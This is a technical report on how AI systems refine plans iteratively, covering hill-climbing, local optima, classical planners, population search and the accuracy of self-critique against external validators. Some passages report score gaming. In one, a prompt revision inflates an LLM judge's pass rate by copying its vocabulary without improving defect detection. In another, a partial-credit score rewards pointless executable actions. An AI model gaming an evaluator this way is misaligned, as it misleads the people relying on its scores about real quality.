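# Iterative refinement of plans by AI: when a rising score means a better plan and when it means an overfitted one

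## How a plan-refinement loop works

Iterative plan refinement improves a plan by revising it repeatedly, scoring each revision and keeping the ones that score higher. A plan here means a proposed course of action, or an artefact that specifies one, that can be revised before or between executions. Examples include sequences of robot movements, holiday itineraries, research designs and programs that an AI agent edits between runs. Planning software has used the method for decades. Since 2023, engineers have also built it around language models, which can propose revisions to nearly any text.

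A plan-refinement loop can fail in two ways that call for opposite remedies. The search may get stuck while the score still tracks the outcome, in which case searching harder helps. Or the search may raise a score that no longer tracks the outcome, in which case searching harder tends to make the plan worse.

Stripped down, the refinement loop fits in eight lines:

```
plan = first_draft()
best = score(plan)
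until stop():
    candidate = propose(plan)
    new = score(candidate)
    if new > best: plan, best = candidate, new    # keep
    else: discard candidate                       # revert
return plan
```

The proposer implements `propose` and may use a set of rules, random changes or a language model. The evaluator implements `score` and may be a program, a test set, a trained model or a language model acting as judge. This version is a form of hill-climbing because it changes the plan only when the score rises. The current plan's neighbourhood is the set of plans that one permitted revision can produce. If no plan in the neighbourhood scores higher but some plan outside it does, the current plan is a local optimum and hill-climbing stops there.

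### A classical planner

The parts are easiest to see in classical planning, the branch of AI that works from a complete formal description of a problem. The description lists the facts that hold at the start (the initial state), the facts that must hold at the end (the goal) and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Planners have used this format since STRIPS, a 1971 program, and many now read it in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

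Blocksworld is a popular toy problem in planning research. Some blocks stand on a table, one block moves at a time, and a block can move only if it is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. The preconditions for moving block C from block A onto block D are that C is on A and that both C and D are clear. The effects are that C is on D, A is clear and D is no longer clear. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last action. A program called a validator can check this by stepping through the actions in order.

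*Planning by Rewriting* (Ambite and Knoblock, 2011) starts from a valid but wasteful plan and improves it. In its example, C sits on A and B sits on D, and the goal is a single tower with A on B, B on C and C on D. A crude planner first puts everything on the table and then builds the tower, which takes five moves: C to the table, B to the table, C onto D, B onto C, A onto B. If a block moves to the table and its next move is onto another block, one of the rewriting rules replaces the two moves with one. The rule applies to C, which can go directly from A to D once B is out of the way, so the plan shrinks to four moves. B still has to move twice, because it must leave D before C arrives and cannot go onto C until afterwards, so four moves is the minimum.

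Here the rules are the proposer and the score is the number of moves, so lower is better. The rewriting procedure produces only valid plans, so the evaluator only has to compare move counts. The loop stops when the plan is good enough or it reaches a resource limit. Other planners also use the loop to repair invalid plans. The planner in *Planning Through Stochastic Local Search and Temporal Action Graphs in LPG* (2011) starts with a flawed partial plan and adds or removes actions, using a score that depends partly on how many inconsistencies remain. Adding an action can introduce new inconsistencies.

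### A language model revising an itinerary

One reason to use a language model to plan a holiday is that a holiday has no complete list of preconditions and effects. Two papers from 2023 are the usual starting point for this kind of loop. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it using the criticism, for up to four rounds with no further training. On a task that required one sentence to include 20 to 30 given words, the average score across three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round and to 49.7 after three. Scores on mathematics problems hardly rose, because the model seldom noticed its own errors.

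*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt and a third component that writes a short note on what went wrong. The actor reads the latest notes before its next attempt. An agent built this way, with a simple hand-written rule for spotting failed attempts, completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. Both designs differ slightly from the eight lines above. Self-Refine's basic algorithm returns the last draft even if an earlier one was better, although Madaan and colleagues added numerical scores to choose among drafts where quality went up and down. Reflexion starts each trial afresh and carries over only the notes.

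Newer systems tend to have an explicit score. The trip planner that Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, marks each itinerary out of 100 with a fixed formula:

| Quality scored | Weight |
|---|---|
| Staying within budget | 30% |
| Use of time | 25% |
| Sensible geography | 20% |
| Variety of activities | 15% |
| Other constraints | 10% |

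The proposer is a refiner that prompts the language model and works first on any quality scoring below 70 points, for instance by swapping a luxury hotel for a mid-range one. The loop ends when the itinerary reaches 75 points overall with at least 60 on each quality. It also ends after five rounds, after 300 seconds, or when a round gains fewer than five points.

Google's trip planner has a simpler keep-or-revert step, described in *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning* (Zhai and Awasthi, 2025). The language model writes only the first draft. An ordinary algorithm then swaps activities between pairs of days for as long as the total score rises. The score rewards both feasibility and closeness to the draft. In one example, the draft schedules a science museum visit after closing time, and the algorithm moves it to an earlier slot on another day. The system in *TriFlow* (2025) is stricter and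 changes the itinerary only if the new version stays feasible and brings a clear benefit.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small project that applies the loop to machine-learning research (Karpathy, 2026). The plan is a program, `train.py`, which defines how a small language model learns, including its architecture, optimiser and batch size. An AI agent edits the file, trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures its loss on validation text, which is not in the training data. The loss is measured in bits per byte, and a lower loss means the model predicts the text better. The agent keeps the edit if the loss falls and otherwise restores the previous version. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight. The evaluation code is in a separate file that the agent is told not to edit, and the human edits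 only a third file, which contains the agent's instructions.

Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026), in *RoboPhD*, class this as greedy hill-climbing. Most of the changes it tries fail. An engineer writing for the publisher O'Reilly reports that Karpathy's own run took 700 experiments to find 20 improvements. The engineer also describes a smaller overnight run in which the agent tried 40 edits, of which it kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. The loss fell by 5.9% in that run.

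A low loss on the validation text is still only a score. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) formally describe the same kind of loop. At each step the agent modifies a training script, trains a model on one dataset and gets feedback from a second. At the end it reports its best model. The researchers keep a third dataset out of the agent's reach and use it only afterwards. Measuring the model on this third dataset is a held-out test, because the agent never sees the result and the loop doesn't use it for selection.

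### Score, outcome value and scoring error

Three letters make it easier to say what a held-out test is for. U is the score, the number the loop raises. V is the outcome value: how good the result of carrying out the plan is by the standard its user cares about. X is the scoring error, the difference between them:

X = U − V

Suppose a courier firm refines its delivery schedule with software that scores planned kilometres, while its customers want their parcels on time. Let U start at 100 points and lose one point for every kilometre beyond 100. Let V be the percentage of parcels that arrive in the promised time slot, and let the firm count one such percent as worth one point. Three successive schedules might look like this:

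| Schedule | Planned km | U | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 60 | 75 | −15 |
| B | 128 | 72 | 80 | −8 |
| C | 120 | 80 | 55 | +25 |

Between A and B, the van stops doubling back, which saves distance and time. Between B and C, the software groups the stops street by street, and customers with a morning slot get their parcels in the afternoon. The score goes up at both steps. Since V = U − X, a revision that raises the score U helps the customer only if the scoring error X grows by less than the score. From B to C, the score rises by 8 points but the error grows by 33, so punctuality drops by 25.

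The size of the error matters less than how it varies from plan to plan. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the same gap for language-model systems and points out that a constant error is harmless. If every schedule scored 20 points too high, the ranking would stay the same and the loop would choose the same plan. Wahi adds that the subtraction makes sense only on a common scale, and that V is an idealisation that people replace with expert review or independent tests. Karpathy's loop has a similar gap, because an edit that lowers the loss after five minutes of training may not help in a five-day run.

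### Four reasons a rising score may not bring a good outcome

A search can get stuck even when nothing is wrong with the score. If the courier's software can only swap two neighbouring stops, it may reach a schedule that no swap improves, even though moving a whole district to another van would save an hour. The loop then needs larger revisions or a new starting point.

A flat score is weak evidence of a stuck search. In the overnight run that O'Reilly published, experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping. The engineer then found that a linter, a tool that tidies code automatically, had been changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file, so the loop was not scoring the programs the agent had written. The linter may have caused the plateau, but nine failures in a row are unremarkable when three in four experiments fail anyway.

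A candidate can also score higher because of noise. Borthwick and colleagues score three competing agents on 20 random examples per round. With so few examples, an agent whose true accuracy is one percentage point higher wins only about 45% of rounds, compared with 33% by chance. A loop that kept only the winner of a single round would discard the better agent more often than not. Borthwick and colleagues accept the noise because small samples leave budget for more rounds, and they combine the results in a running rating like those used in chess. Plain hill-climbing doesn't combine results across rounds, so it keeps candidates that scored well by luck, and more of these turn up as it tries more candidates.

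A score can also leave something out, as planned kilometres leave out punctuality. Nimasha and colleagues saw this when their refiner worked on the budget alone. The share of commonsense requirements that the itineraries met (not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice, for example) fell from 88.9% to 81.1%, though the share of itineraries that passed every check still rose from 25% to 35%. When the refiner worked on all the constraints, the commonsense figure rose to 91.9% and the overall pass rate to 45%. These numbers are rough, since the pass rate of the same unrefined planner is 25% in one comparison and 20% in the other.

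An evaluator can also measure the right thing incorrectly, and a revision can exploit the error. Wahi reports on a working system in which one language model looked for defects and explained its findings, and a second model judged the explanations. One revision of the first model's prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Adding a missing term to the formula would help the courier but would not have helped here, because the judge was already supposed to be checking the reasoning. In practice the two faults overlap, because a judge that never checks the facts is easy to fool with confident prose.

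More search is the right fix only when the search is stuck. Search pressure, or how strongly the loop selects for a high score, grows with the number of plans tried, the number of steps taken and the distance from the proposer's ordinary output. When the score is noisy, incomplete or open to exploitation, extra pressure may favour plans with a large X over plans with a large V. The loop then overfits the metric, which means the score rises through features that don't improve the outcome. Overoptimisation occurs when the loop continues past the point where further gains in score lower V, as the courier's did after schedule B. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

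## Local optima and plateaus in the search for better plans

Suppose the score is perfect, so that the scoring error X is zero for every plan. Hill-climbing can still stop at a local optimum.

### The Sussman anomaly

A three-block puzzle called the Sussman anomaly shows how this happens. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. In this example, the score is the number of these two conditions that hold after the plan's last action, and the loop considers only plans whose actions are all possible.

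The empty plan scores 0. Of the three actions possible at the start, only putting B on C scores 1, so hill-climbing chooses it. The blocks now form a tower with B on C and C on A, so only B can move. If a revision can only append an action to the end of the plan, the one available revision puts B back on the table. That would lower the score to 0, so the loop stops with half the goal met.

Suppose a revision can now insert an action anywhere in the plan. Inserting "move C to the table" at the start leaves the score at 1, because B still ends up on C. But it clears A, so appending "put A on B" then raises the score to 2.

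| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| B onto C | 1 |
| B onto C, B to table | 0 |
| C to table, B onto C | 1 |
| C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 2 |

Allowing insertions isn't enough to get the eight-line loop from the start of the report past "put B on C". The loop keeps a candidate only if `new > best`, and the crucial insertion just ties the best score. With `new >= best`, the loop would accept it. Whether the search gets stuck therefore depends on both the neighbourhood and the treatment of ties. But a loop that accepts ties can move endlessly among plans with equal scores, for instance by repeatedly moving C to the table and back onto A.

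### Plateaus, benches and local maxima

Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz named and measured these features of a search space in *When Gravity Fails* (1997). Their evidence comes from logic puzzles rather than plans. Each puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions, called clauses, that each involve three variables. A revision flips one variable. They count the clauses that fail and try to minimise that number. To match the rest of this report, the score here is the number of clauses that hold, so their "local minimum" becomes a local maximum.

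- A plateau is a connected set of candidates with the same score, extended as far as it will go. Single revisions lead from any member to any other without changing the score.
- A local maximum is a plateau whose outside neighbours all score lower, although something better exists elsewhere.
- A bench is a plateau with at least one exit, meaning a candidate that has a higher-scoring neighbour.

If revisions can only append actions, the plan "put B on C" is a local maximum containing a single plan. If revisions can also insert actions, the plan lies on a bench, a plateau with at least one exit, meaning a plan that a single revision can improve. Here, "C to table, B onto C" is an exit. A loop that rejects ties will also stop on a bench, unless the first plan it reaches there is an exit.

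To see which feature does more harm, Frank and colleagues ran GSAT on randomly generated puzzles with 100 variables and 430 clauses. GSAT is a search program that always makes the best available flip, even if that flip gains nothing. About 85% of the plateaus it reached with one clause still failing were local maxima. Most of these maxima were small, with a median of 48 candidates, but 35 of roughly 900 had more than 1,000. Benches were typically 10 to 30 times as large and usually had many exits.

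The local maxima were also shallow. In smaller puzzles of 50 variables, the search could usually escape by letting one more clause fail. Finding the right clause was harder, and a systematic search sometimes had to examine tens of thousands of candidates first.

These proportions don't hold for every problem. When Frank and colleagues built puzzles from ten loosely linked clusters of variables, local maxima became less common, but the benches grew and had fewer exits. They suggest detecting and avoiding small local maxima where those are common, and making large jumps or restarting where the main difficulty is finding a way off benches.

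### Enforced hill-climbing

Planning programs face the same difficulty. Hoffmann and Nebel addressed it with a method called enforced hill-climbing, published in 2001 in *The FF Planning System*. Their planner, FF, builds a plan by appending actions. This neighbourhood fails on the Sussman anomaly, but FF compensates with a more informative score and a wider search.

The score estimates how many actions remain, so a lower score is better. To compute it, FF solves a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false. For instance, a clear block stays clear even after another block is placed on it. A solution to the simplified problem is called a relaxed plan, and its length is the score.

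The search then goes as follows:

1. Estimate the distance to the goal from the current state.
2. Examine the states one action away. If one has a smaller estimate, move there.
3. If none does, examine the states two actions away, then three, and so on, until one has a strictly smaller estimate.
4. Append the whole path to the plan, discard the other states examined, and start again from the new state. Stop when the estimate reaches zero.

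The third step widens the neighbourhood only when necessary. Suppose the score were still the number of goals met and the search had reached "put B on C". It would continue despite the immediate drop in score and find a solution four actions later: B to the table, C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The finished plan would have five actions, and two of them would be wasted.

FF's estimate avoids the trap. The shortest relaxed plan from the starting position has three actions. Putting B on C leaves the estimate at three, because B must come off C and C must come off A before A can go onto B. Moving C to the table lowers the estimate to two, so the search moves C first and finishes in three actions.

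Hoffmann and Nebel prove that enforced hill-climbing always succeeds on problems without dead ends, which are states from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. On such problems, a path to the goal exists from every state the search reaches, and the goal has an estimate of zero, so the widening search must eventually find an improvement. This can take a long time because the number of states to examine may grow exponentially with the number of steps.

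The number of steps needed to escape a local optimum or plateau depends on the kind of problem. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2005) analysed 30 families of common planning benchmark problems. He assumed an ideal estimate of the distance to the goal, the length of the shortest possible relaxed plan, which is too slow to compute in practice.

| Property under the ideal estimate | Families out of 30 |
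|---|---|
| No dead ends that the estimate fails to recognise | 24 |
| Also a fixed limit on the steps needed to escape a local optimum | 17 |
| Also a fixed limit on the steps needed to leave a bench | 12 |

A fixed limit is one that holds however large the problem gets. Of the 17 families in the second row, 13 have no local optima. In the 12 families in the last row, enforced hill-climbing takes time that grows only polynomially with problem size. In Logistics, where trucks and aircraft deliver parcels, an exit is never more than one step away. FF itself uses a rougher estimate, but Hoffmann reports that it excels in 11 of these 12 families.

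A family of planning problems can be hard even without local optima. In the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, the ideal estimate equals the number of discs not yet in their final place. This estimate creates no local optima, but it stays constant over benches whose size grows exponentially with the number of discs.

Small changes in how a problem is described can matter as much as the problem itself. Blocksworld has no local optima under the ideal estimate if blocks move directly from place to place, but the local optima can be arbitrarily deep if a robot arm has to pick up and put down each block as separate actions. In one of Hoffmann's examples, B sits on A, the arm is holding C, and the goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The right first step is to put C on the table. In the simplified problem, however, the arm can stack C on B straight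 away, because B still counts as clear afterwards, so the estimate rises from three to four when the arm takes the right step.

Dead ends are worse, because widening the search cannot escape them. In the Mystery benchmark, trucks burn fuel that cannot be replaced. The simplified problem never uses up fuel, so the estimate can look good even after a truck is stranded. If enforced hill-climbing fails, FF starts over with a slower search that considers all reachable states in order of their estimates. Kaynar (2026), in *Variants of Enforced Hill Climbing*, compared versions of the method that differ in details such as how long the search stores visited states, and found that none was complete on every problem.

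### Rewriting a complete plan

FF extends an unfinished plan, while Ambite and Knoblock's method, Planning by Rewriting, starts from a plan that already works and applies rewriting rules to it. In a block-stacking problem, these rules shortened a plan from five moves to four. The method suits problems where it is easy to find a valid plan but hard to find a good one.

When the planner works with complete plans, the evaluator can measure things an unfinished plan doesn't yet have, such as the total running time of a database query. The user can also stop the search at any moment and still have a usable plan. In the simplest version of the search, the planner either accepts the first rewrite that scores better than the current plan or generates all the rewrites and takes the one with the best score.

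The rules that define the neighbourhood also determine which plans the search can reach. One of Ambite and Knoblock's applications is a query that combines, or joins, tables stored on different computers. Suppose the first plan joins tables 1 and 2 and then adds table 3, but starting with tables 2 and 3 would be more efficient. If the only rule swaps the two sides of a join, the search can never reach the better plan, even if the loop accepts ties or temporary losses. The planner also needs a rule that regroups the joins.

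### Ways off a plateau

If a better plan is reachable, several standard methods can keep the refinement loop from stalling. All of them extend or redirect the search, which helps only while the score is accurate. The table is based on Frank and colleagues' analysis of how some of these methods behave.

| Method | Change to the loop | Effect on a bench | Effect at a local maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
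| Fair tie-breaking | Among equally good revisions, make the one unused for longest | Probably finds exits sooner | Stays stuck |
| Random steps | Sometimes make a random revision whatever its score | Can leave | Can leave, but may fall straight back |
| Tabu list | Forbid reversing recent revisions | Can leave, but may miss an exit | Can leave |
| Simulated annealing | Sometimes accept a worse candidate, less often for big losses and late in the search | Can leave | Can leave |
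| Restart | Begin again from a new starting point | Leaves, and loses its progress | Leaves, and loses its progress |

Random steps work better than one might expect, perhaps because the local maxima in the logic puzzles are shallow. If the search can usually escape a maximum by satisfying one fewer clause, an occasional bad flip will often be enough. Two bad flips in a row work even better, since after only one the search often returns straight to the same maximum.

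Restarts help only if different attempts run into different obstacles. Hoffmann and Nebel randomised enforced hill-climbing in many ways and restarted it after a failure, but found no test problem on which one restart did significantly better than the one before. The problems on which the first attempt failed apparently had so many dead ends that randomisation could not avoid them.

### A population of itineraries

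A loop can also develop many plans side by side. This takes more computation per round, but the search can continue when one plan stops improving, and the loop can combine good parts of different plans.

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of this kind, Mind Evolution. Its plans are itineraries and meeting schedules written in ordinary language. A program checks each plan against the constraints, scores it and lists the violations. A language model then analyses the problems in the role of a critic and writes a revised plan in the role of an author. Each revision can draw on up to five parent plans, and higher-scoring plans are more likely to become parents.

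The system keeps four separate populations, or islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. Parallel workers don't stay different on their own; research agents, for example, can converge on the same ideas. Copies of the best plans move from island to island. Every three generations, the system clears the two weakest islands, and the language model picks strong, substantially different plans from the whole population to refill them.

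Lee and colleagues compared Mind Evolution with two simpler methods, each limited to 800 candidate plans per problem. Best-of-N writes independent drafts until one passes. Sequential revision starts ten drafts and revises each for up to 80 turns, using the same critic and author as Mind Evolution. All three methods used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. They were tested on three tasks. In TravelPlanner, the task is to plan a complete trip within a budget. The other two tasks come from a benchmark called Natural Plan. One is to order a list of cities around fixed dates and direct flights, and the other is to fit in as many meetings as possible.

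| Problems solved (average cost per problem) | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 5.6% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Best-of-N | 55.6% ($0.47) | 77.2% ($0.10) | 69.4% ($0.39) |
| Sequential revision | 82.8% ($2.75) | 74.4% ($3.23) | 62.0% ($2.53) |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% ($0.29) | 96.2% ($0.17) | 85.0% ($0.52) |

These results are for the validation problems. On separate test problems, Mind Evolution solved 95.2%, 94.1% and 83.8%. When a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, attempted the validation problems that Flash had failed to solve, the validation totals rose to 100%, 100% and 98.4%.

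Independent drafts did better than long chains of revision on both Natural Plan tasks. Lee and colleagues chose ten chains of 80 turns over a single chain of 800 because they rarely saw any improvement after turn 80. A search stuck at a local optimum could produce this pattern, but so could a model that loses track in a long conversation.

One example shows how an itinerary can get stuck. The traveller wants to see a show in Madrid between days 3 and 7, but sequential revision produced a trip that ends in Madrid on days 12 to 16. The trip also includes a flight from Riga to Santorini that doesn't exist. The number of days in each city is correct. Moving Madrid forward changes the dates of other cities and the flights between them, so a revision that fixes the show can easily break another part of the plan.

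The population accounts for only part of Mind Evolution's advantage. On ten-city trips, four islands solved 87.5% of problems, while a single large population with the same number of candidates solved 77.4%. On TravelPlanner, giving the model the checker's list of violations raised the success rate from 76.1% to 91.1%. TravelPlanner has unstated rules, such as ending the trip in the city where it began, that a model can learn only from the checker. Best-of-N drafts each plan independently, without that feedback, so it trails Mind Evolution on this benchmark partly because it lacks information and partly because its search is weaker.

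### Partial credit

A checker that only accepts or rejects creates a vast plateau, because every invalid plan gets the same score. Mind Evolution avoids this by counting violations. A robot planner described by Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, gives partial credit for the part of a plan that can be carried out. A language model proposes a sequence of actions, and a validator runs through it until an action is impossible. A valid plan scores 1. Any other well-formed plan scores

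0.1 + 0.7 × k/n

where n is the number of actions in the plan and k is the number that execute before the first failure.

The formula scores a failed plan higher the more actions it completes before failing, which gives the search a gradient to follow. A ten-action plan that fails after three actions scores 0.31. If a revision fixes the fourth action and the plan now fails after six, it scores 0.52, and if it fails after nine, it scores 0.73. Under simple acceptance or rejection, all three would score the same, and hill-climbing would have no basis for choosing between them.

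But k/n measures how much of a plan can be carried out, even if its actions make no progress toward the goal. A plan to pick up a block and put it down again ten times scores 0.80 because all 20 actions execute. An eight-action plan that is correct except for its last action scores only 0.71. Adding five of these pointless pairs of actions to the front of the plan that scored 0.31 raises its score to about 0.56 without fixing anything.

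Something similar happened in an example from Nukapotula and colleagues. The task was to build a tower of three coloured blocks using actions that had been given misleading names.

| Candidate | Actions that execute | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 0.31 | Fails at the fourth action |
| 2 | 16 of 16 | 0.80 | Runs to the end, misses the goal |
| 3 | 9 of 14 | 0.55 | Fails at the tenth action |
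| 4 | 8 of 8 | 1 | Valid |

The second candidate repeatedly picks up blocks and puts them down, and it finishes with only part of the tower built. The third candidate's first eight actions match the valid plan produced by the next revision, but the useless actions after them lower its score to 0.55. A loop that reverted every lower-scoring revision would have discarded this candidate. EvoPlan keeps a population of candidates, and its next revision removed those extra actions.

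In this case, keeping a population of plans did not increase the number of problems solved. On 100 puzzles with disguised names, a simpler loop that repaired one plan at a time, using the same model and validator messages, solved 88, while two runs of the population search solved 82 and 74. The population search did find shorter plans. On the 67 puzzles that all three runs solved, its plans averaged 1.25 actions more than the minimum, compared with 2.24 for the simple loop. One possible reason is that the validator identifies the exact action that failed and the condition it lacked. With such precise feedback, repairing a single plan may seldom get stuck, so exploring alternatives mainly yields shorter solutions. The model proposing the plans mattered more than the search method. These runs used Qwen3-32B, and when Nukapotula and colleagues switched to Gemma 4 31B, EvoPlan solved every puzzle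 of this kind.

Partial credit can lead the loop to waste revisions on a poor candidate, but it can't get an invalid plan accepted. An invalid plan can score at most 0.80, and the loop stops successfully only when the validator accepts the plan.

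## Self-critique and external validators as tests of a plan

When no validator exists, developers often have a language model judge its own plans, which is called self-critique. The model sometimes rejects valid plans and accepts invalid ones. For tasks where a plan is either valid or not, a short calculation shows how accurate self-critique must be for repeated revision to be worthwhile.

### How accurate the check must be

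Let each new plan be valid with probability q. The check wrongly rejects a share f of valid plans and wrongly accepts a share g of invalid ones. After a rejection the model drafts another plan from scratch, and the loop returns the first plan that the check accepts. A round can end in three ways:

- The plan is valid and the check accepts it, with probability q(1 − f).
- The plan is invalid and the check accepts it, with probability (1 − q)g.
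- The check rejects the plan, and the next round starts with the same odds.

A rejection costs time but doesn't change the odds. The share of returned plans that are valid is therefore

final accuracy = q(1 − f) / [q(1 − f) + (1 − q)g]

Without a check, the first draft is valid with probability q. The loop beats this if 1 − f is larger than the denominator, which is a weighted average of 1 − f and g. The loop therefore helps exactly when 1 − f exceeds g, that is, when the check is more likely to accept a valid plan than an invalid one. Almost any informative check meets this condition, but one that barely meets it improves the result very little.

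| Valid drafts (q) | Valid plans rejected (f) | Invalid plans accepted (g) | Final accuracy | Average drafts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 5.6 |

A stricter check accepts fewer invalid plans but requires more drafts before one passes. The same check also gives worse results on harder problems, because fewer of the drafts are valid. If only one draft in ten is valid, a check that correctly judges 90% of valid drafts and 90% of invalid ones accepts as many invalid plans as valid ones.

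Real checks vary widely in strictness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such error rates, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A model trained to score mathematics answers accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If half of all drafts were right, the formula would give 71% accuracy with the lenient check and 97% with the strict one. However, the strict model's figures come from artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to reject than a model's natural mistakes.

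### Limits, hard problems and spoiled plans

Real loops also have a limit on the number of rounds. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that with at most N drafts, the probability of returning a valid plan is the final accuracy above multiplied by

1 − (1 − s)^N

where s is the denominator of the formula, the probability that the check accepts a given draft. Raising N brings the result closer to the formula's value but never above it. Extra search therefore cannot make up for a lenient check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) likewise finds a persistent gap between imperfect checks and an oracle, a check that is always right.

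The formula also treats all problems as equally hard. In one of Iyengar's examples, a small language model solves a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The figure calculated from the measured success rate on each problem is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

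Most refinement loops don't draft from scratch, either. They revise the previous plan, and a revision can spoil a plan that was already correct. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, analyse the case where the model revises its answer every round, with no check to stop it. Let c be the probability that a correct answer stays correct and r the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. Then

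next accuracy = c × accuracy + r × (1 − accuracy)

and accuracy approaches r / (1 − c + r), wherever it began. With c = 0.9 and r = 0.2, the limit is 67%. A model that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, but one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. Yang and colleagues found that this curve closely matched five rounds of revision by eight models on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, though not planning.

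A loop that revises only rejected plans can break a valid plan only if the check wrongly rejects it. False rejections therefore do more harm than the simple formula suggests.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

The best-known evidence against self-critique concerns GPT-4, a model from 2023. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had it propose a solution, criticise the solution in a separate query and try again, for up to 15 rounds. Each new attempt came with the full history of earlier attempts and criticisms. They used 100 problems from each of four tasks:

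- In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it must colour a set of points so that no two linked points match, using a limited number of colours.
- Blocksworld is the block-stacking problem from the earlier sections.
- Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules with misleading names, so that putting a block down becomes "succumb".

All four tasks allow mechanical checking. For the two planning tasks the researchers used VAL, a standard validator for PDDL plans.

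| Accuracy | One attempt | Self-critique | Validator says right or wrong | Validator reports first error | Validator with 15 fresh attempts | Validator with 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

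Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks and raised it in Blocksworld, while a validator in the same loop raised accuracy on all four. In the last two columns, GPT-4 received only the original question each time, with no history or criticism, until the validator accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain, and with 25 attempts it gave the best result on three of the four tasks. Without a validator, taking the most common of 15 answers did about as well as a single attempt.

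Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come largely from enough guesses and a sound validator, and that the content of the criticism matters little. Their Blocksworld results fit this conclusion less well, because reporting the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%.

They also measured how often GPT-4 misjudged a solution. The fourth column below shows the result of the simple formula, given these error rates and the accuracy of a single attempt.

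| Task | Invalid accepted (g) | Valid rejected (f) | Accuracy from the formula | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 29% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 11% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 75% | 55% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 19% | 0% |

Graph colouring is the only task where GPT-4 accepted invalid solutions more often than valid ones, and the formula correctly predicts that self-critique will make the results worse. The model often objected to colourings by citing edges that weren't in the graph, including for 72 of 100 correct colourings. The loop then discarded good answers and reached its round limit with worse ones.

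In Mystery Blocksworld, the formula predicts an improvement only if the loop has no limit on the number of drafts. The check accepts about 0.6% of drafts, so the loop would need roughly 170 on average to get one accepted, but it stopped at 15.

The Game of 24 result has a different explanation. Most of the wrong expressions in the error-rate test were artificial, made by changing a number or an operation or by generating an expression at random. The published counts imply that GPT-4 accepted about 10% of the artificial expressions but 25 of the 71 wrong expressions it had written itself (35%). A critic that shares the proposer's weaknesses is worst at catching the errors that the loop produces. Many of the problems were also too hard for the model, since even 15 fresh attempts with a validator solved only 28%.

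In an earlier Blocksworld paper, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) report that GPT-4 judged 38 of 45 invalid plans (84%) to be valid. This figure overstates g, because they counted only the final plan from each loop, and the loop ends as soon as the model accepts a plan. GPT-4 accepted 92 plans, of which 54 were valid. If 40% of drafts were valid and the redraws were independent, this split would mean that GPT-4 accepted valid plans at about twice the rate of invalid ones. Such a check is informative but weak, which fits the modest rise in accuracy from 40% to 55%. With VAL as the check, accuracy reached 88%.

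### LLM-Modulo

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, from the same research group, Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models retrieve plausible text rather than reason from first principles. For many computational problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one, but on this view that doesn't help a language model, because it guesses in both cases. Kambhampati is also wary of having people criticise the plans, because a person who knows the answer can unintentionally steer the model towards it.

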